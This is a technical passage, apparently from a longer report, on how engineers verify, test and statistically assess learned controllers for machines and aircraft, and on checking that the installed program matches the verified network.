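V = x² − 0.44xm + 0.4m²

falls at every step from every state except zero, so the machine does settle. The counterexample disproved the first certificate (a function whose properties imply the requirement), not the stability of the loop. An assessor who reads "falsified" in a report should therefore check which claim it refers to. A simulated run that breaks the safety limit is evidence against the controller, whereas a single step on which V rises may only mean that the engineers chose the wrong V.

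### Barrier functions

If the only requirement is to stay out of danger, engineers can use a barrier function instead. It is a function h that is positive at safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For a machine that moves continuously in time, Li and colleagues require

rate of change of h ≥ −αh(x)

at every safe state, where α is a positive constant, unrelated to the slope of the relaxation. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Closer to it, h has to fall more slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, so the machine cannot cross.

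The corresponding condition in discrete time is h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − a)h(x), with a between 0 and 1. The function h(x) = 1 − x² meets it for the example machine. At a deviation of 0.9, h is 0.19, and one step later it is 0.80. The verifier again works on a box and must prove that each state in it either satisfies the condition or is already unsafe.

A barrier function does not prove that the machine settles. Starting at 0.9, a loop with x' = −x would swing between 0.9 and −0.9 forever without crossing the limit, and h would stay at 0.19. A release that requires both safety and settling therefore needs a second proof, such as one based on a Lyapunov function or a reachable set.

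### When the measurements are wrong

So far the policy has received the exact deviation. If the sensor adds an error e, the policy responds to x + e and the example machine follows

x' = 1.2x − 0.7(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.7e.

With errors of up to 0.01, as in the operating range, a deviation of 1 shrinks to at most 0.507 in one step. The machine would stay within the safe interval even with errors of up to 0.71 at every step. Errors of up to 0.8 are too large. Calculating backward from the limit shows that the worst errors can push the machine past it in one step from any deviation above 0.88, in two steps from any above 0.64, in three from any above 0.16, and within four from any deviation at all.

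Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this calculation for nonlinear machines with several state variables. Engineers first define a margin l(x) that is positive at safe states, such as 1 − |x| for the example machine. They then calculate the lowest margin M that the worst errors can cause between time t and the end:

M_t(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest M_{t+1}(x') over all permitted errors.

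At the final time, M equals l. Engineers compute M recursively backwards from there, and every starting state where M is positive is safe for the whole period. For a machine that moves continuously, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid of states.

The method depends on a fixed controller. Lin and colleagues point out that the standard theory assumes a controller that chooses the best command using the true state, which no real controller knows. With a fixed controller, there is no command left to choose, so they can combine the plant, sensor and policy into one system on which only the errors and disturbances act. For a complicated network, they use alpha-beta-CROWN to calculate an interval at each grid point that contains every command the permitted errors could cause, then assume the worst command in that interval.

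Lin and colleagues tried this on a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line from camera images, and a short formula turns these estimates into a turning rate. The aircraft must stay less than 10 metres from the centre line. They calculated the margin over a 20-second period on a grid of about a million states, which took at most two seconds. The aircraft stayed on the runway even with the worst combination of estimation errors, as long as the errors stayed within bounds covering 99.68% of those in the test images.

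The remaining 0.32% of errors fall outside the bounds. If the camera takes ten images a second and the errors are independent, one occurs about every half minute. A single such error probably wouldn't push the aircraft off the runway, because the calculation assumes the worst error within the bounds all the time, but the proof no longer applies after it. With bounds covering 99.7% of the errors, the same controller failed the check, while controllers with different settings passed. The engineers could therefore improve the guarantee by retuning the formula, without retraining the network.

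In Lin and colleagues' second case, a rover drives at night with its headlights off to save energy, and its position error grows by up to 0.1 metres a second. They compared a network with the predictive controller it had learned to imitate. The network had consistently larger sets of unsafe starts, partly because it imitated imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands were loose. They also simulated the predictive controller 10,000 times from each grid state, with random errors. The simulations missed many unsafe starts that the reachability calculation found, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

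On a grid, the computer solves the equation only approximately, and careful bounds on the network do not remove that error. An assessor should ask how the engineers estimated the error and whether the calculated margin is large enough to cover it.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

A network that performs well can still be hard to verify, so engineers may train the controller and its certificate together. One method alternates between training and searching for states that violate the certificate, then adds those states to the training data. Li and colleagues report that this method often requires specially designed starting weights and that the resulting network can still be hard to verify.

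Certified training uses the verifier's bounds directly. If the claim requires some quantity to be positive, the training program calculates a certified lower bound for it on each box and adjusts the weights to raise any negative bound. When training cannot raise a bound far enough, the program divides the box and continues. For a simplified quadrotor model, this method produced a network that the verifier could check five times faster than one trained on violations.

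The method favours controllers that are easy to verify and can reject good ones that are harder to verify. If the example machine's command is u = −kx, any k between about 0.29 and 3.14 is safe, but plain intervals with four pieces can prove the safety limit only for k between about 0.57 and 2.29. A training program that relied on this calculation would therefore reject the safe controllers outside the narrower range.

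Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller for a drone with ten state variables. Their certificate proves contraction, which means that any two runs of the machine approach each other over time. On the example machine, deviations of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.4 and 0.2, so the distance between them halves. Contraction is useful for a drone that has to follow a planned flight path, because the path is a possible run, so the drone converges towards it.

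The proof required finding the largest value that a ten-by-ten table of numbers could produce when each entry was known only as an interval. Checking every combination of extreme values would have taken more than 10³⁰ calculations, but a known theorem reduced this to 1,024. Training began on a small region around hovering flight, and the region was enlarged each time the bounds proved contraction. The controller and the certificate each used a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

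The result does not prove that the drone stays in the certified region, and in simulation some runs left the region and then returned. The method also does not yet enforce limits on the commands. Harapanahalli and colleagues list both gaps as future work. Until someone closes them, the certificate supports claims about following a flight path but not about avoiding obstacles.

### How large a problem current tools can solve

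Early verifiers looked for exact answers. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, searched for an input that would violate a stated property and proved the property if none existed. Each ReLU that could be either on or off can double the number of cases to check, so Reluplex split a ReLU into separate cases only when necessary. Its best-known test was on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. The properties concerned the network's response to a single encounter situation, so even a complete proof did not verify how the network and aircraft would behave together over the flight that followed.

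Two annual competitions measure progress on these two problems separately. VNN-COMP mostly concerns the relation between a network's inputs and outputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. The most recent round took place in Lisbon in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran all the tools on standard cloud hardware, which makes the running times more comparable than those in separate papers.

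ARCH-COMP has a category for closed-loop systems controlled by neural networks. Four tools took part in 2026, with 12 benchmarks. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reports better results than the year before. It also reports speed-ups of up to a factor of ten on TORA, the cart benchmark on which the combined forward and backward method was slower.

The next table gives examples of the problem sizes researchers have solved. The times come from different computers and the claims differ in strength, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

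| Machine model | State variables | What the calculation covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft (Lin and colleagues) | 3 | Staying on the runway for 20 seconds | Up to 2 seconds |
| Rover at night (Lin and colleagues) | 3, plus time | Safe starts for up to 5 seconds | About 30 minutes |
| Car (Akinwande and colleagues) | 4 | Reaching a goal and avoiding danger for 50 steps | 19 to 49 minutes, forwards only |
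| Aircraft attitude (Akinwande and colleagues) | 6 | Reaching a goal and avoiding danger for 10 steps | 97 to 120 minutes, forwards only |
| Drone (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | Contraction in a fixed region | 11 minutes, including training |

Going from four to six variables increased the running time even though the period was much shorter. The drone calculation was faster despite its ten variables because the network had been trained to make the proof easier, and because contraction in a region is a weaker claim than avoiding danger.

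Some tools still cannot solve certain problems of this size. Akinwande and colleagues tested an older tool that calculates states from which a machine must reach its goal. It returned an empty set for the car model and failed on two of the three attitude controllers. Another older tool often reached its time limit on the larger models, and on the attitude model its sets were more than 2,900 times as large as those of the new method. An enclosure that loose is still correct, but it may include unsafe states that the machine cannot reach, which would make it useless for a proof.

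Many learned controllers that work on real machines are well beyond this scale. The four-legged robot's adaptation module takes 2,100 numbers as input, and the tokamak policies take readings from dozens of magnetic sensors at once. Tools can calculate bounds for large networks near a single input, but releasing a controller requires bounds over the whole operating range, and for the plant as well as the network. For such controllers, a manufacturer can realistically hope to prove only narrower claims, for instance that no permitted measurement produces a command above a certain size.

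### A proof about the model or about the machine

The main objection to all these proofs is that the machine may not follow the equations they are about. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot that grasps space debris. Engineers formalised its requirements and checked them with several methods, including program proofs. Tests on a physical rig then revealed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

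Engineers can answer part of this objection by including the uncertainty in the proof. Suppose actuator wear means the gain b of the example machine can be anywhere between 0.21 and 0.7. The verifier then treats b as a second input. The four pieces that proved the limit for a new machine are no longer enough, since the piece from 0.5 to 1 gives a bound of 1.095. If the verifier keeps halving only the pieces that fail, it succeeds with 12 pieces. The smallest are next to the safety limit, where the true value can reach 0.99, leaving almost no room for error.

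If the interval extends down to 0.199, the value the measurement in the previous section could not rule out, the verifier finds a counterexample in which a deviation of 1 leads to a deviation of 1.001.

The unexplained term w from the previous section can enter the proof too. Li and colleagues give a condition in which a disturbance may raise V by a limited amount:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w).

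Here ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance. If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, the machine stays in the region where V is at most ρ. For the example machine, V = |x| works with κ = 0.5, ρ = 1 and ψ(w) = |w|. The limit therefore holds for disturbances of up to 0.5 at each step, which matches the largest repeated push for a new actuator in the previous section.

Every uncertain quantity makes the calculation larger. A proof for the example machine's whole operating range would have five inputs: the deviation, the previous measurement (because of the delay), the growth factor, the gain and the sensor error. Dividing each input's range into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, compared with ten for a single input. Branch and bound can avoid many of these divisions, but for a machine that already has six state variables, a few more uncertain quantities can make the calculation time out before it produces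 a proof.

Wider intervals also make it more likely that the proof fails for a good controller. The worst combination of load, wear, delay and sensor error may never occur on a real machine, yet the proof has to cover it. Engineers can exclude a combination only if they have evidence that it cannot occur, for example because the machine will not start below a certain temperature.

A proof that includes uncertainty still depends on the intervals being right. If the disturbance on a machine reaches 0.6, a proof for disturbances up to 0.5 remains mathematically correct but does not apply to that machine.

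## Testing the fixed controller and estimating its failure rate

For most learned controllers, a manufacturer can prove only narrow claims, and only about a model of the machine. The rest of the evidence must come from tests, which can uncover faults that the model leaves out and help estimate how often the controller will fail. That estimate is usually weaker than people expect, because even thousands of successful runs are compatible with a failure rate too high for a safety function.

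### From simulation to the real machine

Engineers usually test in order of increasing cost and danger, starting with simulation of the whole closed loop. This shows how the network's commands change later measurements, the effect Lippi warns about. Feeding recorded measurements to the network would be easier but wouldn't show that effect. A simulator can run thousands of cases overnight, including ones that would wreck a real machine, but it can't show the effects of anything its model of the plant omits.

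Next, engineers connect the real control computer to a simulated plant, which they call hardware-in-the-loop testing. The computer receives artificial sensor signals and has to return its commands as fast as it would on the machine. This exposes late commands, lost messages and numbers too large for their storage format. Suppose the example machine's computer is slightly too slow, so that every command responds to the previous measurement. The loop is then

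x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t − 0.7x_{t−1}.

If the deviation has been 1 for two steps, it now swings back and forth and takes 17 steps instead of 5 to settle within 0.05. A simulation in which commands take effect instantly would miss this. But this stage still uses a model of the plant, so it cannot show whether the model is right.

Only supervised runs on the machine can show whether the simulator left out effects such as friction or a sensor offset. Engineers start with small, slow movements while a person or an independent device stands ready to stop the machine. They can do only a few runs and have to avoid the most dangerous conditions. They also can't observe what would have happened without each intervention. Salako and Muhammad point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) that a safe outcome after braking does not show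 that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened from data recorded before the intervention, and the result depends on their model. The cautious choice is to count an intervention as a failure unless the reconstruction clearly shows otherwise.

*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in a similar order on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. A small network replaced the robot's standard controller for position and orientation. The researchers first ran 10,000 cases in the training simulator for each of ten random seeds. The policy they later flew came within 10 cm and 20 degrees of its target in 92% of cases, whereas a policy trained without gradually increasing difficulty did so in fewer than 10%. They then used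 a NASA simulator that runs the robot's own control code.

After that, the real robot floated on air bearings over a granite table, with and without an arm attached. The table allows movement in one plane only, so the policy did not control the real robot's full motion until it was in space. There the robot undocked but stopped somewhat short of its half-metre target. The flight showed that the policy could work in orbit, but a handful of manoeuvres gives very little evidence of how often it would fail.

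### Searching for failures

Random tests are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose the example machine can receive a push w of up to 0.6 in either direction at every step, so that x' = 0.5x + w. Three pushes of 0.6 in the same direction take the deviation from 0 to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, which is past the safety limit. If a simulator picks each push uniformly at random from this range, only about one three-step run in 5,200 exceeds the limit.

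Falsification is a directed search for such a run. Engineers define a safety margin for the whole run, here the smallest value of 1 − |x_t|, and a program changes the pushes to reduce it. A negative margin means the controller has failed. With no pushes, the margin is 1. Raising the third push to 0.6 reduces the margin to 0.4, raising the second as well reduces it to 0.1, and raising the first too reduces it to −0.05. The program needs only a handful of runs because the margin, unlike a pass-or-fail result, shows after each change whether the run came closer to failure.

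In a larger system, the search can get stuck at an input where every small change increases the margin, although a failure exists elsewhere. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes FalsifyAI, a method for neural-network controllers that combines local search with a measure of coverage to choose new starting points. Even a good search can miss failures, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that a system is safe. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) tested a search on models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16, with requirements chosen so that a standard method would find a violation in 55% to 90% of attempts. The standard method therefore missed an existing violation in 10% to 45% of attempts.

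A search may also find a failure that would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failures instead. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as reinforcement learning in which a second program, the adversary, chooses the disturbances. The adversary's reward is higher for failures that are more probable under a stated model of the disturbances. In an early application, the method was used to search for the most likely paths to a mid-air collision with a prototype collision avoidance system.

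Suppose the pushes on the example machine follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. A machine at rest reaches the safety limit after a single push of 1, or after three successive pushes of 0.19, 0.38 and 0.76. The sequence of three pushes is about 20 times as likely as two steps without a push followed by a push of 1. An engineer who protected the machine only against single large pushes would miss the more probable failure.

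Training records list situations in which the policy failed, so they can help testers choose where to search. But the policy kept changing after those failures were recorded. *DreamTest* (2026) warns that the failure labels may therefore be outdated. It reruns the recorded situations with the final policy and counts only failures that occur in the reruns.

The best search method depends on whether the tests run in a simulator or on a real machine. In a comparison on simulated tasks, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) found that one method needed nearly six times as many tests as another on one task, but found the first failure in less time. That method has the advantage in a simulator, but the one needing fewer tests would be preferable on a real machine, where every test takes time and causes wear.

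### A recent study of a learned car manoeuvre

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a policy for the J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins 180 degrees and drives on in its original direction. The policy is a learned schedule of commands for five phases, with conditions for switching between them, rather than a neural network. Its developers had reported a 90.11% success rate on dry asphalt from a single starting condition.

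Chandra Shekar's team ran 1,152 simulated trials, one for every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four speeds and three headings for switching phases, day or night, and three durations for continuing the run afterwards. To pass, the car had to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, and have almost stopped rotating and sliding when the policy handed back control.

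Only 195 of the 1,152 trials passed (16.9%). In 666 of the 957 failures the car turned too little, in 271 it turned too far, and in 20 it turned correctly but had not settled. The car failed all 288 trials that began half a second after the simulator placed it on the road, probably because it was still settling on its suspension. Whether it was day or night made almost no difference, as expected.

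The grid gives common and rare combinations equal weight, so the policy's failure rate in real use may differ from 83%. The switching speed and heading are also part of the policy, so changing them tests altered versions of the controller. But even the best combination passed only 56.2% of its 96 trials, far below the reported rate.

The switching speed and heading also interacted, so testing one setting at a time would have been misleading. Starting to counter-steer later helped at a switching speed of 10 metres per second but prevented a complete turn at 6. Chandra Shekar and colleagues then tried an adaptive search that starts with extreme combinations and looks for the boundary between passing and failing. In 631 trials, it found 181 of the 195 passing cases but missed two small groups of them. Such a search could also miss a small group of failures surrounded by successes.

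The team also recorded two J-turns with a real car, at low speed and in conditions the simulation had predicted to be safe. The car turned by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6. But the comparison exposed a fault in the simulator, which had produced sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, more than any tyre can achieve on asphalt, while the car's body hardly rolled. The simulated turning angles seem usable as evidence, unlike the simulated forces.

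### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

A search can show that a failure is possible without giving its frequency, because the search program picks disturbances for their effect. Rare-event estimation also makes failures more common in the tests, but it corrects for this afterwards. One method is importance sampling. Engineers draw the disturbances from a distribution that produces many failures, then multiply each failure by a weight:

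weight = (probability density in real use) / (probability density in the test).

Suppose one normally distributed push with a standard deviation of 0.2 hits the example machine at rest. The machine fails if the push is greater than 1 in either direction, which has a probability of about 5.7 in ten million. Ordinary simulation would need about 174 million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10%. If the engineers instead draw pushes with a standard deviation of 1, about a third of the runs fail. A failure just past the limit has a weight of 0.00003. The average weight, counting successful runs as zero, estimates the original failure probability, and about 2,700 runs are enough for the same accuracy.

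The weak point is the assumed distribution. If the real standard deviation is 0.25 instead of 0.2, failures are about 110 times as common. Engineers may have plenty of data on ordinary pushes but almost none on the extreme ones that determine the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad note that methods for accelerating rare events typically depend on detailed data or validated simulation models. Importance sampling can also miss a whole kind of failure if the test distribution rarely produces it, and the estimate may then look precise even though it is far too low.

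### What a run without failures proves

Engineers often have a controller that has passed every test, and they want to know how high its failure rate could still be. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of no failures in n tests = (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% upper bound, they look for the value of p that would make such a good result only 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost −p, so

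p ≈ 3/n.

According to the rule of three, if a controller completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 such runs, the bound is about 0.3%. With one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to about 6.3/n. These approximations don't work for very few runs. The exact formula gives a bound of 53% after four runs without a failure, so a few successful manoeuvres in orbit are weak evidence that the failure rate is low.

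The bound means that a controller with a failure probability of 3/n or more would have passed all the tests at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the controller is good enough. Some reports give an average instead of a bound. The formula in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), for example, comes to (failures + 1)/(n + 2), or about 0.1% after 1,000 runs without failure. An assessor comparing two reports has to check whether each one gives a bound or an average.

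The rule also works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. The table shows how many hours the controller would have to run without a dangerous failure to support different limits on that rate at 95% confidence.

| Limit on dangerous failures | Hours needed | One machine | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
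| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The number of independent tests may be much smaller than the number of runs. Suppose engineers make 100 runs on each of ten days, and each day's temperature determines whether all of that day's runs succeed or fail. They then have ten independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent tests would give. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets an assessor express doubt about independence with a model in which a failure can make the next one more or less likely.

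### The case against proving very low failure rates by testing

The last row of the table corresponds to a familiar requirement for critical aircraft systems, at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend the number itself as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

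Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. For a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, they calculated that the expected wait for the first failure would be more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

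They also examined several ways around the problem, including repairing each fault that testing reveals and extrapolating the improvement. In the data for one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. This is harder with a learned controller, because retraining it after a failure can change its behaviour everywhere, not just in the case that failed.

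Running several different programs and taking a majority vote prevents fewer failures than it would if the programs failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If three programs each failed once in a million executions and their failures were independent, two of them would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and simultaneous failures were far more common than independence would predict. Three networks trained from different random seeds would probably have the same problem if they shared a simulator and a reward, because an error in either could cause all three to fail on the same inputs.

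Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. Even if a manufacturer's development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable controllers out of ten, the chance that the next one will be too is only 92% by the corresponding formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), and that figure holds only if the new project is similar to the old ones.

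One argument against generalising from a software test to neighbouring inputs is that a tiny change in input may trigger quite different behaviour. This applies less strongly to neural networks. A ReLU network without memory is continuous, so sufficiently similar measurements lead to similar commands. If engineers can prove a limit on how much a small change in test conditions alters the closed loop's response, each test also covers a small region around it. For a network with many inputs, however, those regions may cover only a tiny part of the operating range.

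With fast computers, a manufacturer running 100 processors, each simulating 1,000 times faster than real time, could collect three million hours of simulated operation in 30 hours. But the resulting bound applies to the simulated machine, not the real one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that such extensive simulation has become feasible. They say the main doubt then shifts to other matters, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result are completely trustworthy. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others had read into the earlier paper, since what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence.

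According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level but says that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. Agogino and colleagues explicitly leave open how much evidence would be enough for a learned component in an aircraft.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference is the most developed reply to these arguments. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believed before the test, but few assessors can justify a complete distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) requires only partial beliefs, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then uses the complete prior consistent with these beliefs that gives the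 most pessimistic result.

Suppose earlier evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that a controller cannot fail anywhere in its operating range. It has now completed a long test without failure, and the assessor wants to know its chance of getting through an equally long period of service. Let s be the probability that a faulty controller would have passed the test. It would get through both the test and the period of service with probability s², so

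chance of no failure in service = (0.9 + 0.1s²) / (0.9 + 0.1s).

The assessor doesn't know s. If s is close to zero, the test would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if it is close to one, the fault will probably not matter in service. The worst value is about 0.49, which gives a 97.4% chance of running without failure for another period as long as the test. For a period ten times as long, the lowest chance is 92.7%, and for any longer period it never drops below 90%. An observer with no prior opinion would give 50% and 9% for the same two periods.

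*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this idea to explain how an aircraft type can enter service after perhaps 1,000 test flights, although it may eventually make a hundred million or more. Authorities initially need to be confident only about the first six months, when the fleet is small. If those months pass without a failure, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. The first users face the most uncertainty, but fewer people are at risk then.

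All of this depends on the assessor's initial 90% confidence. If the assessor starts with 50% instead, the chance of getting through an equally long period falls to 83%. A proof that covers the whole operating range could support the 90%, but the assessor would still have to allow for errors in the plant model and the proof software. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often supposedly proved properties turn out to be false, which an assessor would need to justify a number.

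A single real failure also shows that the controller is not fault-free. The 2020 paper extends the method to autonomous vehicles because AI systems do fail in operation, and older versions of the method assumed tests without failures. The manufacturer of a policy that fails in 8% of simulated cases, as Astrobee's did, cannot argue that the policy is fault-free and would have to narrow the operating range or estimate the failure rate directly.

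### Pooling hours from identical controllers

Testers can pool operating hours from all machines that run the same fixed controller. If 100 machines run it continuously for a month, they accumulate about 73,000 hours. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on the dangerous failure rate is 3/73,000 per hour, or about 4 per 100,000 hours. Testers can't pool hours this way for controllers that keep learning, because their policies diverge.

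Updates limit this advantage. If the manufacturer installs a new version every month and starts counting again, no version gets a better bound than 4 in 100,000 per hour, however many years the fleet operates. Supporting a bound of one in a million per hour would take about 3.4 years with the same version on all 100 machines, or about four months with 1,000 machines. Some evidence may carry over from one version to the next, but the manufacturer would have to justify this separately.

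Above all, the pooled hours have to match the use for which the manufacturer claims the bound. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program has no reliability independent of its environment. Suppose only 10 of the 100 machines lift heavy loads. Together they run for 7,300 hours in the month, which gives an upper bound of about 4 failures per 10,000 hours. A customer who lifts only heavy loads should use that bound, which is ten times the fleet's.

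The age of the machines is easy to overlook when counting operating hours. A fleet of 342 machines collects three million hours in its first year, all from machines less than a year old. If actuators begin to wear out in year five, the record doesn't show how the controller behaves with a worn one. That evidence would have to come from endurance tests, or from a few machines that accumulate hours faster than the rest.

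The machines must also run the same installed program with the same settings, and their memories must start in the same state or within a range the claim covers. Their failures must be independent, which is doubtful if one heatwave or power disturbance affects an entire factory. Operators must also notice and report every failure. If they report only half of the dangerous events, the 3 in the rule of three becomes a 6.

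The records also have to include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that made 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log listed only "four failures", the assessor could not tell them apart. They find that even conservative use of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### When the controller has learned the wrong objective

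A controller can also do well in tests after learning something other than what its engineers intended. Suppose a robot arm learns to put parts into a tray that always stands at the left end of the bench. "Put the part in the tray" and "put the part at the left end" earn the same reward, so training does not favor the intended rule. If the arm passes 10,000 tests with the tray in its usual place, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. That bound is correct for those conditions, but the arm may fail every time once someone moves the tray.

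Langosco and colleagues reported a well-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a policy for a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the policy still avoided obstacles competently but often pursued the wrong goal, running past the coin to the end of the level. In a machine, such a failure can be worse than clumsy behaviour, because smooth movement gives a supervisor little warning.

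In the J-turn study, the test score hid a related problem. The policy's training objective covered only the car's final heading, collisions and jerky motion. The test software's built-in score was similarly loose, since it accepted errors of up to 25 degrees and included the time after the policy had handed back control. By that score, the best combination of settings had a 54.2% success rate. Under the stricter criterion, no trial with those settings completed the turn. The car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and came closer to 180 only by coasting afterwards. Acceptance criteria should therefore come from the requirements instead of the training objective, although this result doesn't show that the policy had learned a wrong goal in the way the game policy had.

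Both rules for the robot arm predict success in every test of the same kind, so more of these tests cannot distinguish them, but one run with the tray on the right can. To design tests like this, engineers can list everything that stayed constant or always occurred together in training, then change one item at a time while keeping the task the same. For the arm, they might move the tray, put a different object in its old place, or change the lighting. They should also try combinations of changes, since a policy may rely on either of two cues and fail only when both are missing.

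If the arm fails and the engineers retrain it with the tray in many positions, it may rely on the tray's colour, which never varied, so the next tests have to change other things. Nobody can list every such cue in advance, particularly for a policy that uses camera images. If neither training nor testing varied a condition, the manufacturer can keep it constant in operation too, for instance by bolting the tray to the bench and making its position part of the operating range.

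## Checking that the installed program matches the verified controller

Most of the evidence so far is about the network as it was on the training computer. The machine runs a converted copy, usually in a different number format, on a different processor and with a deadline for every command. Each of these differences can change the commands even without retraining, so engineers have to show that the evidence also holds for the installed program.

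### From the training computer to the real-time loop

Engineers first export the network to a file that other software can read, commonly in the ONNX format, which lists the layers and weights. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX does not necessarily fix the order of the arithmetic operations, so the same file can give slightly different outputs on two platforms.

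The next step is to remove everything used only in training. Kresse and Lampert (2025), who follow this path from training to chip in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, drop the critic networks and the exploration noise.

Quantisation then replaces the usual 32-bit numbers with integers of fewer bits. Kresse and Lampert's rule amounts to

integer = round(q · x / s), clipped to the available range,

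where s sets the scale and q is the largest integer size. With three bits the integers run from −4 to 3, so q is 4. If s is 1, the commands come in steps of 0.25 from −1 to 0.75, and a command of 1 becomes 0.75. Engineers can quantise a finished network, or they can apply the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Kresse and Lampert chose the second method because the first often performs worse, particularly with small networks.

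A compiler turns the result into machine code, or into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure for one task. Finally, a scheduler starts the program at regular intervals, after the sensors have delivered their measurements and before the actuators need a command.

### Why EASA's process verifies twice

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through verification. For machine learning, EASA uses a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describe the steps:

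1. Engineers set requirements for the learned component, prepare the data, choose candidate networks and metrics, and train.
2. They evaluate the trained model on test data it has not seen.
3. They implement the model on the hardware and software it will use in operation.
4. They verify this implemented version, including its running time, its memory use and whether it still performs as required.
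5. They independently check that the data were suitable and correctly used, and verify the requirements of the whole system.

A second verification is needed because the first applies to a model on a development computer, and the installed program may behave differently. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call this risk "deployment divergence" in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Under EASA's objective LM-06, applicants must document every transformation between training and operation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. A manufacturer that later changes the processor needs an impact analysis even if every weight stays the same, because the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

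Structural coverage, a standard measure of software testing, is little help here. It is the share of the code that the tests execute, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can reach 100% for a neural network. If the two-neuron program computes ReLU with a maximum function, a test at x = 0.5 runs every line but does not show whether the program is correct at x = −0.5.

EASA designed the process for networks trained on labeled examples, and Cima and colleagues' case study is a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. The second verification should work equally well for a policy trained by trial and error, because it compares two versions of a network regardless of how the first got its weights.

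### When a proof in real numbers fails in floating point

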